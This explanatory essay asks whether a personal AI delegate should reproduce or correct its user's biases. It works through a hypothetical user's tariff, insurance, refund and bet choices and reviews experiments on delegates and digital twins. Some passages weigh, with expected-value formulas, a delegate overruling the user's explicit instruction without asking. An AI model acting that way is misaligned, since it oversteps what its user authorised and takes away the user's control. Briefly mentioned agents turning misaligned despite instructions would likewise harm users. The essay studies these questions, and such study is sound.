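# Should a Personal AI Delegate Reproduce Its User's Biases and Mistakes?

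## What a personal AI delegate does, and when copying and correcting differ

A personal AI delegate makes choices for one person, the user, and carries them out. It might switch an electricity contract, book a train or pay a bill, guided by a model of what the user would choose. It needs this model because no user can specify everything in advance.

People's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want. People act on false beliefs, change their minds when someone rewords the same offer, and spend money they had planned to save. Psychologists and economists have studied these patterns for about half a century, and behavioral welfare economists work on how to judge what is better for a person whose choices are inconsistent. Anyone who builds a delegate faces a practical version of that problem. When the user would have made a mistake, the delegate can copy it by making the same mistake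 on the user's behalf, or correct it by choosing what the user would have chosen without the mistake.

An adviser recommends an option and leaves the person to act, while a delegate acts for them. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press draws the same distinction in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026): chatbots answer questions and retrieve information, while agents act on the user's behalf. In The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), Roy Ka-Wei Lee notes that people can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands them could spend their money or cancel a booking before they notice. An adviser can also lay out the facts and let the user choose, biases included, but a delegate has to make the choice itself, and whatever it buys either matches what the user would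 have bought or differs from it.

### What delegates do for people now

Meta and OpenAI both launched AI delegates for consumers in September 2026. Meta's Muse, released on September 8 for adults in the United States, can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It pays through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which more than 1 million businesses accept directly. For purchases elsewhere, Link issues a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase. OpenAI's dots, launched on September 29, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. People now also delegate economic decisions such as choosing insurance to such systems, according to the research paper *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026).

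Delegation is still rare, at least in shopping. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150.

Many users also want something between the two roles. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. Their willingness to delegate varied a good deal by area. In written answers, they tended to favor having the AI do much of the work while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. Muse works roughly this way, checking with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

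Requiring the user's final approval makes the choice between copying and correcting matter less, but the agent still has to make it. Before proposing an option, the agent must decide whether to look for what the user would have picked or for something better. If it corrects for a user's mistake, the user may undo the correction at the approval step, as when a person who wrongly believes that a rival product is cheaper rejects the correct proposal. The agent's proposal can also influence the user. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept the final say.

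### Predicting the user or serving the user

Developers can build a delegate to predict the user's choice and carry it out, or to serve the user's interest. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the dots launch announcement, comes close to the first aim. It says that the agent learns the user's preferences and way of thinking, and that its real worth shows when it delivers work as if the user had finished it. Some of the benefits that Meta advertises for Muse, such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill, fit the second aim. A user would welcome these results whether or not they resemble what the user would have managed alone. Both texts are marketing, and neither company commits to one aim over the other.

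It is easier to check whether a delegate predicts its user's choices than whether it serves the user's interests. Researchers can test prediction by comparing the delegate's choices with the person's own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) did this with agents that learned either from people's written descriptions of their preferences or from their past choices. Nobody can observe a person's interests directly, so there is no comparable standard for judging whether a delegate serves them.

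The vocabulary for these aims comes largely from the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether an AI agent should do what a person intends it to do or what is good for that person, and what it should do when the person lacks important information or reasons badly. His answer begins by separating six things to which a developer might align an agent:

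- Instructions: the agent does what the user tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the user meant by the instruction.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the user's behavior shows the user to prefer.
- Informed preferences: it does what the user would want if rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the user.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

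Each target responds to a fault in an earlier one. Instructions fail when an agent takes them literally, as when King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. Intentions are better, but they can rest on misinformation, and an agent that acts quickly will meet situations the user has formed no intentions about. Revealed preferences fill that gap because an agent can observe the user's behavior. Gabriel's main objection to them is that people sometimes prefer what harms them because they don't know the effect of a choice, are addicted, or severely discount the future.

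Copying is close to alignment with revealed preferences, and correcting is close to alignment with informed preferences. Gabriel notes that to get from revealed to informed preferences, a developer must pass the observed preferences through a corrective filter. Observation alone does not supply that filter, so someone has to decide what counts as being rational and informed.

Correcting in this sense also stops short of Gabriel's fifth target, the user's objective interest. A smoker might know the risks, feel no conflict about smoking and make the same choice on any day. A delegate that aimed at the smoker's objective interest might refuse to buy the cigarettes, while one that only corrected errors would buy them because it had found no error. Gabriel observes, citing Hume, that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with almost any end, including a harmful one.

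It follows that copying and correcting often come to the same thing. If a user knows the relevant facts, chooses the same option however a seller displays it, and sticks to plans when the time comes, then a perfect predictor of that user's choices is already doing what the user would want on reflection. The two come apart only where the user errs or is inconsistent. (An agent can of course fail at both. *Et Tu, Brute?* shows that agents can become misaligned even when their prompts tell them to act in the user's best interest, which is a defect in the agent and has nothing to do with the user's biases.)

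### Maya's four choices

The departures are easier to compare for a single invented user, Maya. She lives alone, has $8,000 in savings and no debts, and has given a delegate access to her accounts and to a long record of her choices. The delegate predicts her well enough to know, in each of four cases, what she would do if she handled the matter herself.

Maya's electricity contract is up for renewal. She uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year and cares only about the total cost. The Standard tariff is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour plus $10 a month, and the Saver tariff is 16 cents per kilowatt-hour plus $30 a month. Maya believes the monthly charges are equal, so she would pick Saver, but it would cost her $840 a year and Standard would cost $720. Her mistake is a factual error, which is a false belief about what the options are or what they lead to.

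A slip happens at a later stage, when a person has the facts right and has decided what to do, but does something else by accident. If Maya had worked out that Standard was cheaper but accidentally tapped the Saver button, she would have ended up with the same contract.

Her employer then asks her to choose a health plan for next year. The Blue plan costs $300 a month and has a deductible of $1,000, so she pays the first $1,000 of her medical bills herself. The Green plan costs $220 a month and has a deductible of $2,500. The plans are otherwise identical, and switching is effortless. Green leaves her $960 better off in a year without medical bills, and Blue leaves her $540 better off in a year when her bills exceed both deductibles, so a sensible person could choose either. Maya knows she is on Blue. She keeps it when the enrollment page labels it as her current plan, but picks Green when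 the page lists the same two plans without the label.

Maya's reversal is a framing effect, a change of choice caused by how the same options are presented. The label is the frame here. A frame is a feature of the choice situation, such as wording, order or a default, that can affect the choice but is not part of the options. Economists also call it an ancillary condition. A frame that someone arranges to steer people is usually called a nudge, which *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) explains as a design choice in the environment that steers decisions without restricting the options. Unlike in the tariff case, Maya believes nothing false about either plan, so the delegate could not settle the matter by telling her a fact.

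The third choice is between money now and more money later. A shop owes Maya a refund and offers her $100 now or $110 in a month. She takes the $100. But if the shop had asked her a year earlier to choose between $100 in twelve months and $110 in thirteen, she would have chosen the $110. Both choices offer $10 for waiting one extra month, yet she changes her answer when she can have the smaller sum immediately. This is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever comes immediately, and so reversing plans when the time comes to act on them. Someone who took the earlier payment in both cases would be impatient but not inconsistent.

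Finally, a friend whom Maya trusts offers her a single bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $150 if it lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. She would gain $25 on average, and with $8,000 in the bank, neither result would change how she lives. She understands the odds but refuses, because the thought of losing $100 outweighs the thought of winning $150. Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, with both measured from a reference point, here the money she has now.

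| Choice | What Maya would do | Copying delegate | Correcting delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity tariff | Saver, at $840 a year | Saver | Standard, at $720 a year |
| Health plan | Blue with the label, Green without it | Blue or Green, depending on the page | Unclear, since either plan could be her "real" choice |
| Refund | $100 now | $100 now | $110 in a month, if her earlier plan is the better guide |
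| Coin bet | Refuse | Refuse | Accept, if loss aversion is an error |

The entries in the last column become less certain from the tariff down. Maya would thank the delegate for the cheaper electricity as soon as she saw the bill. In the other three cases, a correction depends on an assumption about her: which page leads to the choice that better reflects what she wants, whether her preferences when planning should outweigh her preferences when collecting the money, and whether her dislike of losses is a mistake at all.

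### Departures and unusual tastes

An unusual preference is not one of these departures. Suppose Maya regularly takes a night train that is slower and more expensive than the flight, because she likes trains. A delegate that relied only on what most travelers do might book the flight and count this as a correction, but the error would be the delegate's. Her choice doesn't depend on a false belief, on how early she books, or on which option the website lists first, so a delegate that copies her and one that corrects her mistakes would both book the train.

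Gabriel discusses a more extreme case, a person who devotes their life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. Some philosophers think this is irrational because the goal is worthless, while others deny that reason can judge goals at all. Gabriel finds little agreement among them and so recommends less disputed alignment targets. A delegate that corrects only errors does not have to settle this disagreement. It would make sure that the person had the right field and a reliable counting method, and would not otherwise interfere.

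To judge whether a choice is a mistake, the delegate can check whether the person would still make it after learning the facts, seeing the options in another form, or deciding well ahead of time. This is a better test than how common the choice is, because framing effects and present bias are widespread and many harmless tastes are rare. The tariff choice would fail the first check, while the night train would pass all three. The coin bet is harder to classify because Maya might keep refusing it however much anyone explained it to her. This is one reason economists disagree about whether loss aversion is an error or a taste.

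### Three possible policies

One policy is to copy everything. The delegate then does what Maya would have done, with less effort on her part, and her choices remain entirely her own. This policy also makes the delegate predictable, which *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* treats as a condition of delegation because users must be able to rely on an agent to follow their intentions. But in the tariff case, copying means Maya pays $120 a year because of a belief she would readily give up. It also lets whoever designed the enrollment page determine her health plan.

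The opposite policy is to correct everything, so that the delegate chooses what Maya would choose if she were informed, consistent and unaffected by how the options are presented. This is appealing because most people who hire help hope for better results than their own. But the delegate needs some basis for judging what she would choose under those conditions, and in the health plan case it is hard to see where that would come from. It will also sometimes act against her explicit instructions. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz worries that personal agents may go beyond what their users told them to do. Kovetz has security in mind, but a delegate that deliberately signs Maya up for Standard after she asked for Saver also goes beyond what she told it to do.

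Political theorists draw a similar distinction between representatives who vote as their constituents would and trustees who vote as they judge best. Unlike a legislator, who answers to thousands of people, Maya's delegate answers only to her.

The remaining policy is to correct some kinds of departure and copy others. A delegate following it might move Maya to the cheaper tariff but still refuse the bet on her behalf. It needs a principle for deciding which departures count as errors, and enough evidence to tell which kind each one is, since the record of her choices shows that she turned down the bet but not why.

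## How far current delegates copy their users' biases

If nobody has chosen one of these policies, what happens to a user's biases depends on what the delegate knows about the user and on the language model that runs it. In recent experiments, some biases passed from the user to the delegate and others did not. The delegates also showed biases that came from the models.

### Learning from choices and from instructions

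A delegate can learn what Maya wants from her past choices or from what she writes about herself. The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Their 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. Finally, the subjects made their own choices from 13 new but similar pairs.

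Ellis and Huang set up two agents for each subject, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the subject's first 13 choices, and the other received only the prompt. Each agent then chose from the new pairs, and its match rate was the share of pairs where it picked the same option as the subject. Subjects had a reason to take the task seriously because their bonus could depend on a lottery one of the agents had chosen for them.

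The agent that saw past choices had an average match rate of 74%, against 71% for the agent that saw the prompt, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent that saw only two past choices did as well as one that saw the prompt, as long as those choices did not come from the easiest pairs. The table also includes a standard economic model that Ellis and Huang fitted to each subject's first 13 choices.

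| What the predictor had to go on | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |
| The same 13 choices, used by the economic model | 75% |

The agent given no information about the subject still matched 65% of choices, presumably because many people choose alike, so the full record of 13 past choices added nine percentage points. Two of the 13 new pairs were easy because one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average. The agent with past choices matched 99% of choices on these pairs and about 70% on the rest, where a coin toss would match 50%.

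The prompts did worse mainly because people found it hard to describe how they choose. When Claude wrote the prompts from the subjects' choices, most of the gap closed. Claude's prompts also relied more on the language of expected value, the average payment that a lottery would give over many plays. Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the subjects did, while the subjects used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude.

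Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar match rates, but the two models handled conflicting evidence differently. In about a quarter of cases, a subject's past choices pointed to one lottery and the prompt to the other. In these cases, an agent given both followed the prompt 67% of the time with Claude and 49% of the time with GPT-5.4. Someone who writes that they want to save but keeps spending might therefore get a more frugal delegate from one company than from another, without being asked which they prefer.

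### The Allais pattern

Both agents did worse with people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of risk. In that theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that no set of values can explain under this theory.

Suppose Maya can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40, and she takes the $30. She then gets a second choice, between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and picks the $40. Either choice makes sense alone, but together they contradict the theory. If u stands for the value she puts on a prize, and winning nothing has a value of zero, her first choice means that

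u($30) > 0.8 × u($40).

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40),

so she should have preferred the 25% chance of $30. The second choice is the same as the first, except that either option now comes with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing before it even starts. Many people still switch, often because a certain prize appeals to them more than its probability alone would justify. Allais took this as an argument against the theory and did not think the people were making a mistake.

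Ellis and Huang's first set of lotteries gave each subject four opportunities to reverse in this way or in the opposite direction. A quarter never reversed, about half reversed once or twice, and 23% reversed three or four times. According to the regression in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the agent given past choices matches about 78% of the choices of someone with no reversals and 68% of the choices of someone with four. For the agent given the prompt, the match rate falls from 77% to 61%.

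Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which they struggle to put into words but still show in their choices. Some of these people may also have been choosing partly at random. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would show two reversals out of four on average, and no agent could predict their next choices. The number of reversals can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the agents were least faithful to the people who departed most from the theory, and it matters for these people whether a delegate copies or corrects their choices.

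### Instructions that carry the writer's traits

The agents in the lottery experiment were trying to act like their users. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people's traits affect an agent even when everyone wants it to achieve the same thing. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. If there was no deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents won more of the $4,000, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. Other participants negotiated with each other directly under the same conditions.

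Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, so differences in taste should not have affected the results. Measured characteristics of the writers still explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and the content of the prompts, converted into numbers, explained 63%. If the instructions had conveyed only the goal, all of the variation would have come from randomness in the model. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions. Better models made little difference.

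The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people bargained for themselves. Users' gender and personality predicted how well their agents did, but sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more detail, though eLLMo sells simulated shoppers and uses the study to promote them. According to its summary, about 300 people took part in each version, and outcomes varied 16.5% more with agents. It attributes about 73% of the variation to who had written the instructions. It also reports that women did worse than men when selling in person, while women's agents did better than men's.

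That reversal is hard to call copying, because the writers' traits affected the results without reproducing the deals they would have negotiated themselves. Someone who is uncomfortable holding out for a high price may have no trouble typing an instruction to do so.

Some human habits disappeared. In the podcast interview *Demand Collapse, Bargaining with Machines, and Behavioral AI Economics*, Imas attributes the wider spread of outcomes to the absence of social norms. People often agree to split the difference, but the agents did so only when told to. eLLMo reports that the share of deals that divided the money equally fell from about 35% to 14%. Imas presents the experiment as proof that such effects can occur, and accepts that designers could reduce them, for example by handing negotiations to a specialized agent.

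People may also leave their biases out of instructions deliberately. Imas describes another study, still running at the time of the interview, in which people first reveal their preferences on matters such as waiting for a reward, then set the preferences of an agent that will actually choose for them from the same options. They tend to give the agent the preferences they would like to have. Imas gave no figures for how much these differ from the ones they revealed. If the result holds, a delegate that learns from Maya's instructions will be more patient than one that learns from her bank statements.

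### Digital twins

The digital twin, a language model that simulates one real person using detailed information about them, is the closest thing to a delegate's model of its user that researchers have tested on a large scale. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. Forty-eight of the questions came from experiments on biases and mental shortcuts, so the twins had direct evidence of how each person responded to tests of some well-known biases. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

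The twins predicted differences between people poorly. Across the outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 0 means the answers are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

They also measured how close each answer came to the person's own. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.83, and an exact match scores 1. The twins averaged 0.748, but a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and one that knew only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, scored 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629. (The twins' score resembles the 74% in the lottery experiment, but the two are not comparable, because a near miss earns credit here and none there.)

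Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted their originals, and two of these help explain why all that personal information made so little difference. First, the twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they represented. Second, the twins' answers were stereotyped, relying more on demographics than on the other information about each person.

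A third distortion is that twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views. The twins' answers also had an ideological slant, showing more trust in other people and less objection to algorithms in hiring than the answers of the people they were modeled on. A delegate with these faults would make more mistakes for some users than for others, and might accept data collection terms that its user would refuse.

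The fifth distortion, hyper-rationality, bears most directly on whether a delegate copies biases. Twins showed knowledge that their originals lacked, and were more likely to choose the answer a careful reasoner would give. They also failed to reproduce two common effects of adding a third option to a choice. In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse version of it is added, and in the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when the new one makes it the middle choice.

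The twins showed more bias when the experiment was famous. They strongly favored the option that applied if they did nothing in a classic test of defaults, but not in a new test of the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the classic result was probably in the models' training data. If so, the twins were repeating what psychologists have written about people in general, and their bias is weak evidence about the person each one represented. Such a delegate could miss the effect of the "current plan" label on Maya because her enrollment page is new to it, and still show a bias she doesn't have because it appears in textbooks.

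Most of these results come from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken. But Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better overall. Models may be more useful for predicting groups. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) suggests that they can stand in for groups of users when developers design and test chatbots. An accurate group average is not enough for a personal delegate, which has to predict one person's decisions.

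### Biases that come from the model

When a delegate knows little about its user, the underlying model's tendencies influence it more. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave four families of language models questions that psychologists had used to find biases in people. Some questions were about beliefs, such as how to predict the next value in a series, and others were about preferences, such as which risks to take. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences.

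Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a good example of the human pattern in 1979. When people are asked to imagine that they have just received $1,000 and can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000, most take the $500. When they are asked to imagine that they have received $2,000 and must either give back $500 or toss a coin to decide whether they give back $1,000 or nothing, most toss the coin. In both cases the safe option leaves them with $1,500 and the coin leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cared only about the final amounts would have no reason to switch.

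Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. On beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. Bini and colleagues suspect that the preference answers come partly from training on people's ratings of a model's responses, and the belief answers from more data and computing power. A delegate that answered this way would detect that Maya's tariff costs more than she thinks, but it might refuse the coin bet even if she would take it.

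All these models are several generations old, and newer ones that reason at length before answering may behave differently. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models consistently choose the option with the highest expected gain when they have no other instructions. A delegate built on one of them that knew nothing about Maya's attitude to losses would accept the coin bet, because its expected gain is positive. It would make the "corrected" choice even though no one had decided that loss aversion is an error.

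However, models that reason can still be swayed by how a choice is presented. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, they added a line of context that changed neither product. The line might present the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary one, or mention a gift card instead of a checking account. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the context suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Presenting the purchase as a treat had the largest effect, and mentioning a gift card had the smallest. Neither larger model size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

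People respond to such cues too, but apparently for different reasons. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that a sense of indulgence makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A delegate that makes the same choice as Maya for a different reason may choose differently from her when prices change.

On shopping sites, the model's bias can be stronger than the user's. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found that ratings, prices, product order and nudges influenced AI agents significantly more than people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that digital twins were hyper-rational, because the twins answered survey questions as a particular person, while the shopping agents chose products on live pages full of cues. Developers can't know whether delegation will weaken or strengthen framing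 effects without testing the delegate on the kind of page where it will make choices.

Models also differ from people, and from one another, in ways that look more like tastes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini avoided risk more than the human participants did, while Claude and DeepSeek sought it. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models discount future rewards more heavily than people do. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favor equal splits when dividing money, more strongly than people do in similar experiments. This preference weakened when the researchers hid the social context, which may help explain why agents told to win a negotiation seldom split the money equally.

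Instructions can change these tendencies somewhat. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor who maximizes expected utility, their answers became modestly more rational. But this instruction brings the model closer to economic theory, which doesn't necessarily make it more like Maya.

### What a match rate measures

An agreement rate alone is not enough to tell how far a delegate copies its user's biases. If a delegate agrees with its user 74% of the time, the disagreements in the other 26% could come from biases it failed to reproduce, tastes it failed to learn, or choices the user made more or less at random.

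Random variation in people's answers is enough to keep any delegate's accuracy below 100%. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which digital twins were 72% accurate. That was 88% of the accuracy with which people's answers predicted their own later answers to the same questions, which implies that people gave the same answer only about 82% of the time. This survey figure does not carry over directly to lotteries, but Ellis and Huang took several of their harder lottery pairs from research on people who choose differently when they face the same pair again.

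The delegate that best predicts a user's choices also leaves out this variation. Suppose Maya has soup for lunch on eight days out of ten and a sandwich on the other two, with no pattern. A delegate that always orders soup matches her 80% of the time. A delegate that orders a sandwich at random on two days in ten would match her only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Developers who aim for the highest match rate will therefore get a delegate that omits her random slips. Reproducing a regular bias, however, improves prediction.

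In practice, a delegate that copies its user makes the choice it estimates the user would most probably have made, which may differ from what the user would actually have done. It leaves out accidental mistakes, keeps the regular biases it detects, and fills the gaps with the tendencies of typical people or of its own model.

A developer can't tell from the match rate whether a delegate has detected a bias. The economic model in Ellis and Huang's experiment rules out the Allais pattern by assumption, yet it matched 75% of choices. Another model they tried, which allows for the pattern, did about as well. To find out whether a delegate copies a particular bias, a developer would have to test for it directly. In Maya's case, the developer could show the delegate the two health plans with and without the "current plan" label and check whether it switches when she does.

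Even that test would not show whether the delegate ought to switch, and researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behavior face the same difficulty. A match rate counts every disagreement with the user as a failure. A delegate that books Maya a flight when she would have taken the night train lowers its match rate exactly as much as one that signs her up for the cheaper electricity tariff when she would not have switched.

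## Factual errors and slips

A delegate has a much better case for overruling Maya about electricity than about trains, because the case starts from her own aim:

- Maya wants the cheapest electricity.
- Choosing Saver achieves that only if the two tariffs have the same monthly charge.
- They don't. Saver's charge is $30 and Standard's is $10.
- So a delegate that chooses Saver because Maya would have chosen it defeats the aim that made her want it.

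To correct her, the delegate needs only the right figure for the monthly charge, not an opinion on how much she should care about money.

John Stuart Mill used an argument of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

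Mill attached two limits to this. The bystander may use force only when there is no time to warn the man. And if the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Both limits apply to delegates. Choosing an electricity contract leaves plenty of time to message the user. If the user read the message and still wanted Saver, perhaps because a relative works for the supplier, that would show that low cost was not the only aim.

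### What counts as a mistake

Standard economic theory has no concept of a mistake, because economists infer what people want from whatever they choose. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a definition that still relies on choices. A person makes a mistake when they misperceive their options and their choice conflicts with what they choose when they perceive the options correctly. An evaluator should set the mistaken choice aside and rank options using the welfare-relevant choices, which are those accepted as evidence of what is good for the person.

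Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American pedestrians in Britain. American visitors often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and many are injured or killed. They wait when they notice the traffic, so stepping out does not show that they prefer being hit to waiting. Bernheim and Rangel would take the choice to wait as a guide.

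The pedestrian has no false beliefs about British traffic but fails to use what he knows, so his case is close to a slip. The definition covers him because it concerns how a person perceives the options at the moment of choosing. The cause of the misperception can be a false belief, a lapse of attention or memory, a bad forecast, or slow learning from experience. Maya's accidental tap on the Saver button fits the definition less well, since she understands both tariffs. In a footnote on such cases, Bernheim and Rangel accept that evidence about what stops people from carrying out their intentions could also matter.

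Maya can also make slips in her instructions. Suppose she asks for a train on Friday the 12th, but the 12th is a Saturday. The delegate can tell that she made a slip, but not whether she got the day or the date wrong. If it books the more likely option without asking, she could end up with a useless ticket.

Under this definition, a mistake is a misunderstanding of the options, so it implies no fault in the user's goals. Given what Maya believes about the monthly charges, choosing Saver is sensible, and it shows that she prefers the tariff she thinks is cheaper. In principle, an evaluator could reinterpret every mistaken choice this way, as a choice among the options the person thought they had. Bernheim and Rangel doubted that economists or psychologists could usually find out what those options were, but a delegate has the advantage of being able to ask the user.

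An evaluator also needs grounds for calling a choice suspect. Bernheim and Rangel describe a person who picks one option when someone describes both aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice based on the spoken description is the better guide. Simpler evidence is often enough, such as the person saying that they misunderstood something or failing a quick test of the relevant facts. If Maya mistakenly says that Saver's monthly charge is $10, the delegate has good reason to suspect her choice. Such evidence helps the delegate decide which of her choices to rely on, but it doesn't allow the delegate to replace them all with its own view of what is good for her.

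### Plain errors in energy and insurance

People make mistakes like Maya's in real markets. Wilson and Waddams Price, in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, studied British households that had changed electricity supplier only to save money. As a group, these households gained less than half of the savings available to them, and at least 17% ended up worse off. The economists ruled out mistaken predictions of electricity use as the explanation.

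An earlier draft, *Irrationality in Consumers' Switching Decisions* (Wilson and Waddams Price, 2005), separates three kinds of error: staying put despite large savings, moving to a supplier that is cheaper but not the cheapest, and moving to a more expensive one. Only the last is hard to explain as anything but an error. People who stay put or settle for a decent offer may think that more searching isn't worth the trouble. A delegate that copied them would be acting as if searching still took Maya's time, even though it can compare every tariff while she does something else.

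Health insurance gives an even clearer test, because one plan can be worse than another whatever happens. Suppose Maya's Blue plan cost $360 a month instead of $300. She would pay $1,680 more a year than for Green, and Blue's lower deductible could save her at most $1,500. Even in her worst year for medical bills, she would lose $180 by choosing Blue.

*Choose to Lose* (2017), by the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, examined how 23,894 employees at a large American company chose among insurance plans that differed only in premiums and cost sharing. Many of the plans were financially worse than another in every case, and most employees chose one of these. Their extra spending came to about 24% of their premiums. Follow-up experiments suggested that the main reason was a poor understanding of insurance.

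Other employers offer similar menus. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor, 2022) estimates that at roughly half of the firms studied, the high-deductible plan was the better deal across a wide range of medical needs. Employees could typically expect to save more than $500 a year by choosing it, often with no added financial risk.

A low deductible can still make sense for someone who couldn't pay $2,500 at short notice, so a delegate should check the user's savings before it treats the choice as an error. Maya has $8,000 in savings, so she could cover that amount. If her delegate learned from her past choices that she "likes low deductibles", it would take her misunderstanding for a preference and renew the bad plan every year.

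### When the delegate might be wrong

So far the delegate has had the facts right. In practice, it will only know that it disagrees with Maya. Let p be the probability that the delegate is right when they disagree, B her gain if it corrects her and is right, and L her loss if it corrects her and is wrong, with both measured against copying. Correcting her is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × L,

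which is the same as

p > L / (B + L).

For the tariff, B is the $120 a year that Standard would save Maya. If she were right that the monthly charges were equal, Standard would cost her $120 a year more than Saver, so L is also $120. The delegate should therefore correct her if it is more than 50% sure she is wrong.

The delegate needs much more confidence to correct some other errors. Suppose Maya wants to pay $20 to reserve a seat on the night train because she thinks a reservation is compulsory, but the delegate thinks it is optional. If the delegate is right, skipping the reservation saves her $20. If it is wrong, she can't board and has to buy a $200 ticket for another train, which leaves her $180 worse off than if she had reserved. The delegate should overrule her only if it is more than 90% sure.

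The delegate can also ask her. Suppose a question would settle the matter and she would pay up to c to avoid the time and annoyance of answering it. Asking is then better than correcting her without asking when c < (1 − p) × L, and better than copying her when c < p × B. A delegate that is 90% sure about the tariff should ask unless she would pay more than $12 to avoid the interruption. The same formulas apply to checking the supplier's website, but that doesn't interrupt her, so c is zero and the delegate should do it first.

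How far a delegate can trust its memory depends partly on the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess wrongly instead of declining to answer when they can't answer a factual question correctly, and calls this the hallucination rate. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

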